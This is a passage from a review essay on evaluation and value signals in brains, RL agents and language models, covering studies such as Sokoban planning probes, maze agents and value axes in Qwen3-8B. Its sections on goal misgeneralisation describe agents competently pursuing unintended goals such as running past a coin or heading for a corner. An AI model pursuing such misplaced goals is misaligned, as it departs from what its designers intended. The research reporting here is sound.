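The first experiment repeated an earlier one that had seemed to support the usual view. Participants learned that choosing one fictional group led to one shape and then to points, while choosing the other led to a different shape and then to a loss. The researchers then reversed what the shapes led to. Participants chose the first group less often when asked to earn points, but their automatic liking for it did not change. Their deliberate liking did not change either, and they considered the first group more moral, so the automatic evaluation might have reflected a sensible judgement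 of character.

The second experiment used pinecones and seeds, which are harder to see as moral or immoral. Participants tried to fatten a piglet for a contest by putting either a pinecone or a seed into a machine. One item made the machine dispense whichever the piglet needed, food or water, and the piglet grew. The other made it dispense the wrong one, and the piglet shrank. After 20 rounds, some participants learned that the next prize would go to the smallest piglet. Others learned that food and water had swapped effects. Neither group used the machine again before the test.

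Both changes weakened the automatic preference for the item that had made the piglet grow. The preference score was 0.38 when nothing changed, 0.22 after the new goal and 0.21 after the swap. The third experiment used a different measure, in which people rated abstract paintings shown just after a brief flash of a pinecone or a seed. On this measure, the preference fell from 0.21 to 0.03 after either change.

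This is evidence for end-relative evaluation in people, since the ratings changed when the goal did, without new trials of the machine. The swap also matters because a stored value that takes the goal as an input could adapt to a new prize, but not to a new link between food and growth. But the preference only weakened or disappeared, and a fully end-relative evaluation would have reversed it. Participants also made no further choices, so the experiments do not show that these automatic ratings would have controlled their choices.

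The results also do not show that people look ahead at the moment of judgement. Melnikoff and Kurdi point out that the brain might simulate outcomes beforehand and use them to update stored values, which people would then use when judging automatically.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

Animal brains seem to produce something like the temporal-difference error. In 1997, Schultz and colleagues described how neurons that release the chemical dopamine respond when monkeys receive juice. An unexpected drop of juice makes these neurons fire in a burst. Once a monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, the neurons fire in response to the light instead. If the juice then fails to arrive, their firing drops below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due.

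The theory gives the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1, the error is 1 when the juice is unexpected. After learning, the error is 1 when the light comes on unexpectedly, 1 − 1 = 0 when the juice arrives as predicted, and 0 − 1 = −1 when the juice doesn't arrive.

An error of this kind requires a prediction, so the recordings suggest that the brain keeps some estimate of future reward. They don't show that the monkey chooses by comparing estimates for its options. The brain could instead have a critic, a component that predicts reward and uses the errors only to train a separate policy for choosing actions.

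### The case against stored value

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not compute economic values in many choices that seem to depend on them. An economic value is a single number for a thing's worth, on a scale that covers everything from oranges to cars. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate such values when it needs to, but doubt that it usually does.

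Simple rules can produce many of the same choices. Someone looking for a flat might compare flats on price alone, and look at size only if the prices are similar. Such a rule can lead her to prefer flat A to B, B to C, and C to A. Fixed values could not produce this cycle, because A would have to be worth more than itself.

Hayden and Niv also question what brain recordings show. The orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, contains neurons whose activity rises with the value of an offer. But in the 1999 study that first reported them, these neurons responded weakly to an option paired with a better one and strongly to the same option paired with a worse one. That looks more like a preference between two options than a value for each. The activity may also reflect attention, planned movements or which item is on offer.

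Bees provide another example of a signal that correlates with value without fully measuring it. A swarm looking for a new home sends out scouts, and each scout checks only three or four of the about 20 features that matter. The scouts then compete for followers until the swarm settles on one site. An observer could find activity in the swarm that correlates with a site's quality, although no bee has worked out the site's overall value.

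In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned about one pair of options that could bring rewards and another that could bring punishments. They then chose between the worse option of the rewarding pair and the better option of the punishing pair. They tended to pick the option from the punishing pair, even though it sometimes brought a punishment and the other sometimes brought a reward. Hayden and Niv conclude that participants had learned which option to favour in each pair, not what each option was worth.

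The result is strong evidence against a fixed value for each option, but weaker evidence against evaluation in general, because a value measured relative to the other option in the pair would produce the same mistake. A relative value would be enough to choose a route. Fox and Loewenstein's reply also applies here, since a brain that learns policies directly may still need values while it learns.

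Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test. If neurons encode value, their response to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should match their response to a single offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of nobody who had tried this. A deeper problem, they say, is that researchers infer value from choices and so have no independent standard to check it against. Such a standard is easier to find for strategies with a clear end. Lieder and Griffiths timed both sorting methods in separate groups of people, so they knew which was faster before anyone chose.

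### Where reward comes from

In most of these experiments, a researcher decides what counts as success. Outside the laboratory, no one scores an animal's choices. The taste of an apple is just another sensation, and the animal has to work out for itself how good it is. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox".

They build on an old theory in which the body has *setpoints*, or desired levels, for things such as food and water. Reward is then the progress an animal makes towards them:

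reward = distance from the setpoints before − distance after

For example, an animal might be 1 unit short of food and 3 units short of water. Its straight-line distance from having enough of both is √(1² + 3²) = 3.16. A unit of food reduces this to 3.00, giving a reward of 0.16. A unit of water reduces it to 2.24, giving a reward of 0.93. If the animal were 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water, the two rewards would swap. The value of a drink would therefore change with the animal's needs, without any new experience of drinking.

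Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also acquire setpoints for money, social status or a career. A student who wants to become a lawyer can judge her actions by whether they bring her closer to law school, without comparing every possible future.

An experiment on managing a virtual zoo gives this some support. Participants chose between offers of lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices were influenced by both the size of the offers and which animal they were short of. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. But both animals were eventually converted into money, which Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge limits what the study can show.

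The theory doesn't cover everything people and animals seek. Animals go on eating after researchers have put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry ones drink saccharin water, which has no nutritional value. Setpoints for food and water are presumably innate, but Juechems and Summerfield admit they don't know how people come by goals such as climbing a mountain. They suspect the process is partly arbitrary and influenced by friends and advertising. They can't say that people choose goals for the reward, because in their theory reward is progress towards a goal.

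### From people to artificial networks

The experiments give good evidence that people can learn from outcomes which strategy to use, and can apply what they learned to new problems. An artificial network trained on outcomes might do the same, but it could also behave similarly for other reasons.

In Lieder and Griffiths's model, the learner checks its predictions about each strategy against what happened. Training a language model with Group Relative Policy Optimization involves no such check, because the method doesn't use a critic to predict rewards.

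A person who thinks for another minute loses a minute she could have spent on something else, but a neural network loses nothing comparable unless its training penalises long answers or its task has a time limit. When a person and a network both use the quicker strategy, the causes may therefore be different.

People also have needs when they take on a task. Juechems and Summerfield point out that an artificial agent's points in a video game are gone once it has learned from them, whereas a person keeps the benefit of a meal or a wage, which changes what she wants next.

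## Experiments on agents trained from scratch

An agent trained from scratch in a maze or a video game starts with random network settings and learns only from the rewards it gets there. It lacks the years of experience that people bring to an experiment, and unlike a language model, it can't have copied an evaluation from what people have written about which methods work. Researchers can also train hundreds of such agents that differ only in which outcomes earned a reward.

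### Choosing between unfamiliar objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object in a maze of 8 by 8 squares. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching it, which ended the attempt, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Twelve agents each learned to find one object. The researchers then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a second object, producing 96 more agents.

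Next they put each agent in mazes that contained two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Some of the objects had a new colour or shape. The 24 objects made 276 pairs, and each agent made 100 attempts at each pair. These agents had seen only one object at a time in training, so they had never been rewarded for choosing between two.

To find out whether the choices followed any order, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score for each agent, like the ratings of chess players. If objects A and B have scores V(A) and V(B), the agent should reach A first with probability

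P(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B))/400))

A lead of 200 points, for example, means that the agent should choose A 76% of the time. This summary can easily fail, because no set of scores fits an agent whose preferences run in a circle, as the flat-hunter's did. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. They also included 190 agents that had trained with a worthless second object in the maze. When near-ties were left out, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in 89.73% of cases.

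This is good evidence that the agents acted as if they valued some objects more than others, but not that their networks contain anything like the scores. Each network did have a critic, but the preferences in the study come entirely from the agents' choices. The objects were also ends rather than strategies, since a red cross is the agent's destination.

In training, an object's colour and shape always appeared together, but the tests separated them. Shard theory predicts that both will attract the agent. Agents did tend to pursue objects that shared a feature with their training goal, but some features attracted them far more than others. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which Brown and Young attribute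 to the type of image-processing network they used. Black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least.

### What a second goal leaves of the first

An agent trained to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses, rather than pursuing only its latest goal. The results were stranger when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

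Brown and Young explain these results with a simple model of how preferences change in training. In a stripped-down version, an agent's liking for an object is its liking for the colour plus its liking for the shape. Training on an object raises both by equal amounts until they add up to 1. The model then gives these values:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
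| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the third row, red already supplies 0.50 when training on the red cross begins, so red and cross share the remaining 0.50 equally. The liking for diamonds doesn't change because the second stage never involves them. Order matters because whichever shape comes second gets less. If the goals are a blue diamond and a red cross, they share no feature and the order makes no difference. The agents showed the same pattern, with strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

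The model closely resembles a classic theory of animal conditioning, which predicts a similar effect called blocking. In blocking, a rat that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone later added to the light.

The full model lets the liking for some features grow faster than for others, and lets training on one feature affect the liking for another. With 57 adjustable numbers shared by all 298 agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. Ignoring attempts in which the agent reached neither object lowers this to 79%. On the first measure, a version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3%, and one that used both stages but not their order scored 87.1%. An agent's history therefore matters a great deal, but the order of events explains only a little of the variation between agents.

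These lasting preferences are not judgments about what serves the current end, since an agent making such judgments would have lost interest in blue diamonds once only red crosses earned a reward. But the experiment was hardly a fair test of this, because the agents received no signal that the end had changed, and the second-stage mazes contained no diamonds, so pursuing diamonds never reduced their reward.

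The preferences count as goals in a modest sense, because every maze was new and an agent that reached a blue diamond had to find its way there rather than repeat memorised moves. This does not establish that the goals are the agent's own, and the study did not test whether an agent would act to keep them. The study also used only one type of network, one learning algorithm and one training run for each sequence of goals.

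### An outer network that sets priorities

An agent may also need to decide which of several goals matters most at the moment. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used one network to make this decision and another to choose actions.

The game takes place on a 3 by 3 grid with a fruit tree and a battery box. The agent starts with 6 units of energy and uses one with every action. Collecting fruit earns achievement points, and collecting a battery restores energy. The game ends when the agent asks for help or runs out of energy, and running out also carries a penalty in achievement points.

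The inner controller learned to act under any balance of priorities between achievement and energy. It estimates two values for each action, one for achievement and one for energy, and picks the action with the highest weighted sum:

score = w₁ × (achievement value) + w₂ × (energy value)

Suppose heading for the tree has a value of 10 for achievement and −2 for energy, and heading for the batteries has a value of 0 for achievement and 6 for energy. With weights of 0.9 for achievement and 0.1 for energy, the tree scores 8.8 and the batteries 0.6. With the weights reversed, the tree scores −0.8 and the batteries 5.4. In the real system, the two value estimates also take the weights as an input, much as goal-conditioned values take a goal.

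Liu and colleagues then froze this controller and trained an outer network to choose the weights at every step. Its only reward was 1 point for each step that the agent survived. They compared it with fixed weights, with two rules written by hand, and with an agent trained directly to survive:

| How the agent sets its priorities | Average steps survived |
|---|---|
| Outer network chooses the weights | 14.97 |
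| Rule: energy while any batteries remain, then achievement | 14.53 |
| Best fixed weights, 0.5 each | 12.88 |
| Rule: mostly energy when energy is low, otherwise mostly achievement | 11.81 |
| No priorities, trained directly to survive | 16.00 |

The outer network beat every fixed balance, but it only slightly beat the rule about batteries, and it seems to have learned a quite similar rule. In 93.3% of the situations where it put nearly all the weight on achievement, there were no batteries left to collect. It also used intermediate weights, while the rule about batteries uses only the two extremes.

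The outer network sometimes gave priority to fruit, even though fruit does nothing for survival. The likely reason is that when energy has top priority and the batteries are gone, the inner controller tends to ask for help, which ends the game early. Giving priority to fruit keeps the agent moving. The agent trained directly to survive collected 0.09 fruits per game, compared with 1.37 for the agent with the outer network. An observer might conclude that the second agent liked fruit, but the priority on fruit was probably just a means of staying in the game.

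The inner controller meets several of the stricter tests for an evaluation. Researchers can read its values, those values determine its actions, and its ranking of actions changes with the priorities. But its designers built it to work this way. They also separated the setting of priorities from the choice of actions, selected the two lower goals, and made survival the overall aim. The experiment therefore shows that this arrangement is feasible, not that it would emerge on its own, and Liu and colleagues claim only feasibility. Their term "emotional preference" refers to the changing weights and does not imply feelings.

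When it runs, the outer network outputs the priority weights directly, without comparing alternatives. A critic estimated how long the agent would survive with different weights, but only to train the network. Survival was also the only overall aim used in training. To test end-relative evaluation, researchers would have to give the network an overall aim as an input, either to survive or to collect as much fruit as possible, and then include combinations of these aims that were not used in training.

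### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent whose designers gave it no planning procedure or model of its game. The game was Sokoban, in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a board with walls. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so thinking ahead helps.

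The agent's network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each square of the board has a matching position in each layer. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at each position to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Both depended on later moves, so the researchers could confirm them only by letting the game play out.

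The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network appeared to build several paths at once, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the paths became more accurate with each extra round of processing.

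The agent also seemed to drop bad plans. In one example, the activations first encoded an obvious but impossible route for a box, and then a longer route that worked. In another, the agent changed which box it planned to move to which target. These are individual examples, and they don't show how the network rejected the first plan. It may have compared estimates of how good the plans were, or just abandoned any path it could not complete.

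To test whether the plans controlled the agent's moves, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a longer one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction that pointed the agent or box along the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent still solved the level, but by the longer route. The ranges below cover the results for the three layers:

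| What had to take the longer route | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 90.1% to 98.8% | 27.8% to 33.7% |
| A box | 56.2% to 80.6% | 4.1% to 31.5% |

Results for the random directions varied widely, but the gap is large, especially for the agent's own route. The timing during training supports the same conclusion, since the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once probes could decode its plans well.

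This is strong evidence that the network represents a plan and that the plan drives its behaviour, but weaker evidence that the network evaluates plans internally. The arrows show which moves the agent is going to make, not how good those moves would be. The intervention inserted a worse plan directly, bypassing whatever process normally selects one. A more direct test would be to find a quantity that falls as the network abandons a route, then raise it and see whether the network keeps the route.

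The study also did not change the agent's goal, which was always to get the boxes onto the targets. Bush and colleagues found further evidence of planning in a second type of network and in an agent trained on a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Option values and misplaced goals

Older experiments had already found internal values and unexpected goals in agents, but did not always test whether these affected behavior. In an early example, DeepMind's XLand agent (2021), researchers could read the agent's internal estimate of its goal's value. When the agent had three ways to meet the goal, the estimate followed the easiest one. This suggests that the estimate reflected the available strategies, but not that it determined what the agent did. The later work on Sokoban did test for effects on behavior by changing the agent's activations, but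 it changed a plan rather than a value.

A second line of work began with agents that kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it and carried on skilfully to the end of the level.

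Success rates can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may be due to the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than to any search for the coin.

The problem was fairly easy to fix in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that it became less common as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over just the last fifth of each level, and their agent then went after coins anywhere. As with the delivery robot's deadlines, variation in training favoured the intended feature, and in this game a small amount of variation was enough.

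The CoinRun agent acts as if it valued the end of the level, but its behaviour cannot show whether it evaluates places or routes. A habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same behaviour.

### The maze agent and its cheese

Mazes are better for telling a goal from a habit, because the route to a given place differs from maze to maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

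In about 5,000 mazes where the two paths separated at some point, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model based on three distances correctly predicted whether it would in 82.4% of cases. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which still mattered after controlling for the number of steps along the path. An agent that evaluated routes by their length should have ignored the straight-line distance, since cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. Instead, nearby cheese seems to have triggered the agent's pursuit of it, as shard theory would suggest.

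Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked where the cheese was. Each channel is a grid of activations that works like a rough map of the maze. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

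Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. This worked best for places near the agent's usual path to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

These experiments show that an internal state influenced where the agent went, but it is less clear that the state was evaluative. The researchers subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector as the agent ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector measured how attractive cheese was, adding it should have made the agent more likely to go for the cheese, unless the attraction was already at its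 maximum. If it represented the presence of cheese, adding it would give the network no new information, and subtracting it would hide the cheese. The second reading fits better, and Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese.

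## Experiments on language models: whether the current strategy is working

A language model solving a mathematics problem may write "Wait", point out a mistake in its working and try another approach. This could be a habit learned from human writing, since people write "wait" too. Alternatively, the network might contain an estimate of how likely its current approach is to succeed, and change course when that estimate falls, much as a person may restart a long calculation that seems to be going nowhere.

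In reinforcement learning, this estimate would be V(s), the value of the current situation. Methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization don't train a critic to estimate V(s), so any such estimate must have formed in the network for other reasons, and researchers have to look for it in the activations.

### A direction built from a guessing game

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for such an estimate in Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. They needed text in which a player's success changes at a known moment, so they used a guessing game. The player gets a paragraph and must rewrite it to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". The only feedback is +1 or −1. After a success or five failed attempts, the player gets a new paragraph with the same rule.

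Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 300 conversations in Qwen's style, covering 50 rules, because Qwen's own games would have been too irregular for this purpose. In each conversation, the player discovers the rule between the second and sixth paragraph and from then on satisfies it on the first attempt. Jiang and colleagues ran Qwen over the conversations and recorded its activations.

They focused on the first paragraph after the discovery. Suppose the rule is to include a dash, and the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The text satisfies the rule only once the dash appears. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens (words or parts of words) after the dash and subtracted the average over those before it. They then averaged these differences across all the conversations to get a direction in activation space, which they call the *value axis*.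 For any other text, they measured how closely its activations point in that direction.

They tested the axis on 25 new rules and measured its AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen token from after the rule was satisfied has a higher reading than a randomly chosen one from before. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The axis scored above 0.95 in two layers of the network.

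This is less impressive than it sounds, because the tokens after the dash always come later in the paragraph than those before it, and a direction that tracked position could also score well on new rules. The player has also stated the correct rule before writing, so the chance of success should be high from the first word. A jump at the dash might therefore mean "requirement met" instead of "likely to succeed". Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the axis may include quirks of the game.

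A variation on the game could separate these possibilities and also test whether the model's evaluation depends on its goal. Researchers could show the model the same paragraph, with a dash near the beginning and a gemstone near the end, under two rules. The reading should rise early when the rule requires a dash and late when it requires a gemstone.

### Confidence in an answer

Better evidence comes from tasks very unlike the game. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen answer 455 questions from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, then asked, "Do you think your answer is correct?" Readings on the axis were higher on "yes" than on "no". The pattern reversed when the researchers asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis does not simply respond to agreement. Readings taken just before the reply also distinguished the questions on which Qwen usually expressed confidence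 from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75. However, these comparisons use only what Qwen said about its answers, so they do not show whether the axis tracks correctness.

The researchers then collected ten solutions to each question. Of the 4,550 solutions, 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck". These solutions had lower readings on average, even compared with others of the same length, and the reading dropped sharply just before the phrase. Because the drop came first, it can't be a reaction to the phrase, although it might reflect the network getting ready to write it.

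Steering the activations along this direction affected both how Qwen described its confidence and whether it persisted with its approach. Steering towards high value made it backtrack less and say more often that a half-finished solution would turn out to be correct. Steering towards low value made it reconsider more often. On programming problems, high-value steering produced shorter programs with fewer comments, and low-value steering produced long ones with rambling explanations. These experiments did not measure whether the model persisted at the right times.

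A test on 225 programming problems gives some idea of what the axis responds to. The researchers compared readings for a correct program and altered versions of it, measuring each gap in units of the typical spread between programs. Shuffling the lines produced a gap of 1.05, and replacing the variable names with single letters produced one of 0.69. Logical bugs and syntax errors were harder to detect with the axis.

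Yet single-letter names don't break a program, as a logical bug can. The readings therefore depended partly on whether the code looked normal. Pattern matching over internal representations could easily produce such an estimate. The estimate would generally be useful, because strange-looking code is often bad, but it would be wrong in predictable cases.

### What preference training changes

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether training a model to make a certain choice changes its readings. They used direct preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. The method has no target for the model's confidence or any internal value.

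The researchers trained 50 versions of Qwen, each to pick one particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list. On average, the versions went from choosing their word 27% of the time to 88%. The share of trials in which that word had the highest reading rose from 21%, close to chance, to 36.2%. In ten further versions trained to avoid a word, the share of trials in which it had the lowest reading rose from 21.9% to 27.3%.

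So training that rewards only a choice can also raise an internal reading associated with success. But the reading changed much less than the choices did. After training, the models nearly always picked the preferred word, though another word usually scored higher on the axis, so the axis can't explain most of their choices.

Jiang and colleagues note another limit in a footnote. The rise to 36.2% occurred when the word appeared in the model's own reply. When the word appeared in the user's list of options, the same measure rose only from 19.3% to 20.2% in the ten versions they checked. They also found that steering an option in the user's text towards high value did not make the original model choose it more often. The model picked the option about 38% of the time without steering and less often with strong steering in either direction.

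They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable an option is. A similar reading in a delivery robot might show more confidence once the robot had set off along route B, but it would not help the robot choose between routes A and B at the start.

The same conversations yielded a second direction that behaves more like a rating of options. The researchers found this *boundary axis* by comparing the paragraph in which the player first satisfied the rule with the next paragraph, which the player wrote knowing that the guess had been right. Preference training raised the preferred word's ranking on this axis in both the user's list and the reply. When the researchers steered an option in the user's text along the axis, the model chose that option 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the axis encodes how good something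 is, meaning how likely it is to win the user's approval. Other researchers have studied ratings of options more directly, using a "preference vector" and a "functional welfare axis".

Confidence could also come from something irrelevant to the task. When told to use their preferred word in variable names, the trained models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Words they had been trained to avoid had the opposite effect. Calling a variable "keyboard" doesn't help a program work, so an evaluation that depended only on the current end would have ignored the name.

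In other cases, the readings matched ability better. Training on simple mathematics problems raised the readings for correct answers to new problems of that kind, but not for a harder set. In ordinary chat, readings were high for requests to extract facts from a text and low for politically sensitive questions. Jiang and colleagues found no such pattern in the base model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant.

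### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for the same kind of information in individual neurons, meaning single numbers in the list of activations. They trained a small network, or probe, to predict from the activations whether the model would reach the correct answer. The probe learned by temporal-difference learning, one token at a time. They then removed the neurons the probe relied on least and found that it predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer, which they call *value neurons*.

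The predictions were only moderately accurate when the model had read the question but not yet begun to answer, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. The models' stated confidence gave 0.52, and question length alone gave 0.62. For the smallest model, length predicted better than the probe on both sets. At this stage, the probe may mostly be detecting how hard the question looks. At the end of the answer, AUROC was mostly above 0.8. *Internal Value Functions* describes a similar method that predicts from a large reasoning model's activations whether a partial line of reasoning will reach the correct answer.

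Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that track the prediction error, and called them *dopamine neurons* by analogy with the brain. They divided each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish it several times from the end of each paragraph. If 3 in 10 attempts succeeded from just before a paragraph and 8 in 10 succeeded from just after it, the error for that paragraph is about 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors, using only paragraphs where the error was above 0.3 or below −0.3.

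In the examples shown, one neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. The relationship was weaker overall. For one model, the correlation between predicted and actual errors averaged 0.28 across layers, where 1 is perfect.

The predictions were still useful. The researchers had three models write four versions of each next paragraph, and continued with the version the probe rated highest. Average accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they picked a version at random. But a program outside the model chose the version. The analogy with dopamine is also limited, because in the theory the brain learns from its prediction errors, while the weights of these models stayed fixed.

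To test whether the models use the value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. One of their comparisons used Wanda, a standard method for finding the parts of a network that matter most. Before any change, the model solved 75.2% of the problems.

| Layer | Value neurons set to zero | Random neurons set to zero | Neurons chosen by Wanda set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
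| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

The same change in layer 2 hardly affected accuracy on simple factual questions, which rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

A simpler explanation is that the damage to the network made each step slightly less reliable, and a single mistake can spoil a mathematics solution with many steps. If each step had a 99% chance of being right, a one-step answer would hardly be affected, but a 100-step solution would be right only 37% of the time. A fall to 1.2% is also strange if the network lost only an estimate of success, because a student who couldn't tell whether her calculation was going well would still get some problems right.

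Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They note that a probe trained on different solutions might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may overlap with those with unusually large activity. Slightly raising or lowering the value neurons' activity would be more informative, because it would show whether the model persisted or reconsidered, as it did in the experiments with the value axis.

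### Why a model without a critic might contain values

Xu and colleagues also suggest why such information might exist in a network that never had a critic. In an idealised kind of reinforcement learning that also rewards variety, the best policy satisfies

log π(a|s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / τ

where τ sets how random the choices are. A capable policy would then carry information about value in its probabilities. Take the two routes without a deadline, worth 0.70 and 0.95, and set τ to 0.1. The difference of 0.25, divided by 0.1, is 2.5, so the robot takes B about e^2.5 ≈ 12 times as often as A.

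However, V(s) is the same for both routes, so it cancels out in the comparison. If the routes were worth only 0.10 and 0.35, the robot would choose between them in the same proportions. Good choices therefore show which route is better and by how much, but not the chance of success, which the probes in these experiments predict. Xu and colleagues offer the argument as motivation, not as a proof.

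Their comparison of models is more direct evidence about where the information comes from. They identified value neurons in a base model and in two models that other researchers had trained from it with reinforcement learning. When they selected the top 1% of neurons in the base model and in one of the trained models, 28% to 29% of all the neurons selected were in both sets, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. This suggests that some of the information was there before reinforcement learning, though the overlap is far from complete.

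### Learning when to use a strategy

If a base model already contains some of this information, it may also already have the strategies. *Thinking models* have had extra training to reason at length before they answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether that training teaches a model new strategies, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step, or when to use the strategies it already has.

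They first used a clustering method to sort the sentences of a thinking model's reasoning into a small number of groups, between 5 and 15 for the models in the main experiment. The method relied on the model's activations, not on predefined groups. For each group, they then found a direction that, when added to the base model's activations, could make it reason in that way.

Next they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution while the thinking model processes the same text. Wherever the two models would write different next tokens, the researchers use the thinking model's activations to identify the kind of reasoning, and add the matching direction to the base model. The thinking model's activations therefore determine when a strategy is used, but the base model has to carry it out.

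They scored the hybrid by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

If the base model solved 40% of the problems, the thinking model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid would have recovered 75% of the gap. In the experiments, the share recovered depended on how the thinking model had learned to reason. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% on average, with the added directions active on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four other models, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, the hybrids recovered only about 11%.

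Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use strategies it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. The claim about reinforcement learning has good support, because so few directions could not have stored the answers to the problems. The claim about imitation is less secure, because a low score might mean that a single added direction was too crude to trigger a strategy the base model already had. The two groups of models also came from different developers and differed in more than the type of training.

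The thinking model also contributed more than the word "when" suggests. It ran throughout and marked every place where the base model needed help. The researchers trained the directions to reproduce the thinking model's next token, so the directions may carry more than a general instruction such as "check this".

Knowing when to use a strategy is close to judging which strategy suits an end. But the experiment does not show what determines when the thinking model uses a strategy. The model might have learned a habit, such as checking after every line of algebra. Or it might check when its estimate of success falls, which would fit Qwen3-8B's backtracking after a low reading on the value axis. Researchers could test this by building a value axis for one of the thinking models and holding its reading steady. If the model then stopped backtracking when it usually would, the timing would depend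 on its estimate of success.

### The right ranking and the wrong move

The evidence so far concerns how well a single approach is working. To choose between approaches, a model also has to compare them. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Represented but Not Used* that a model can contain the information needed for a good comparison and still make the wrong choice.

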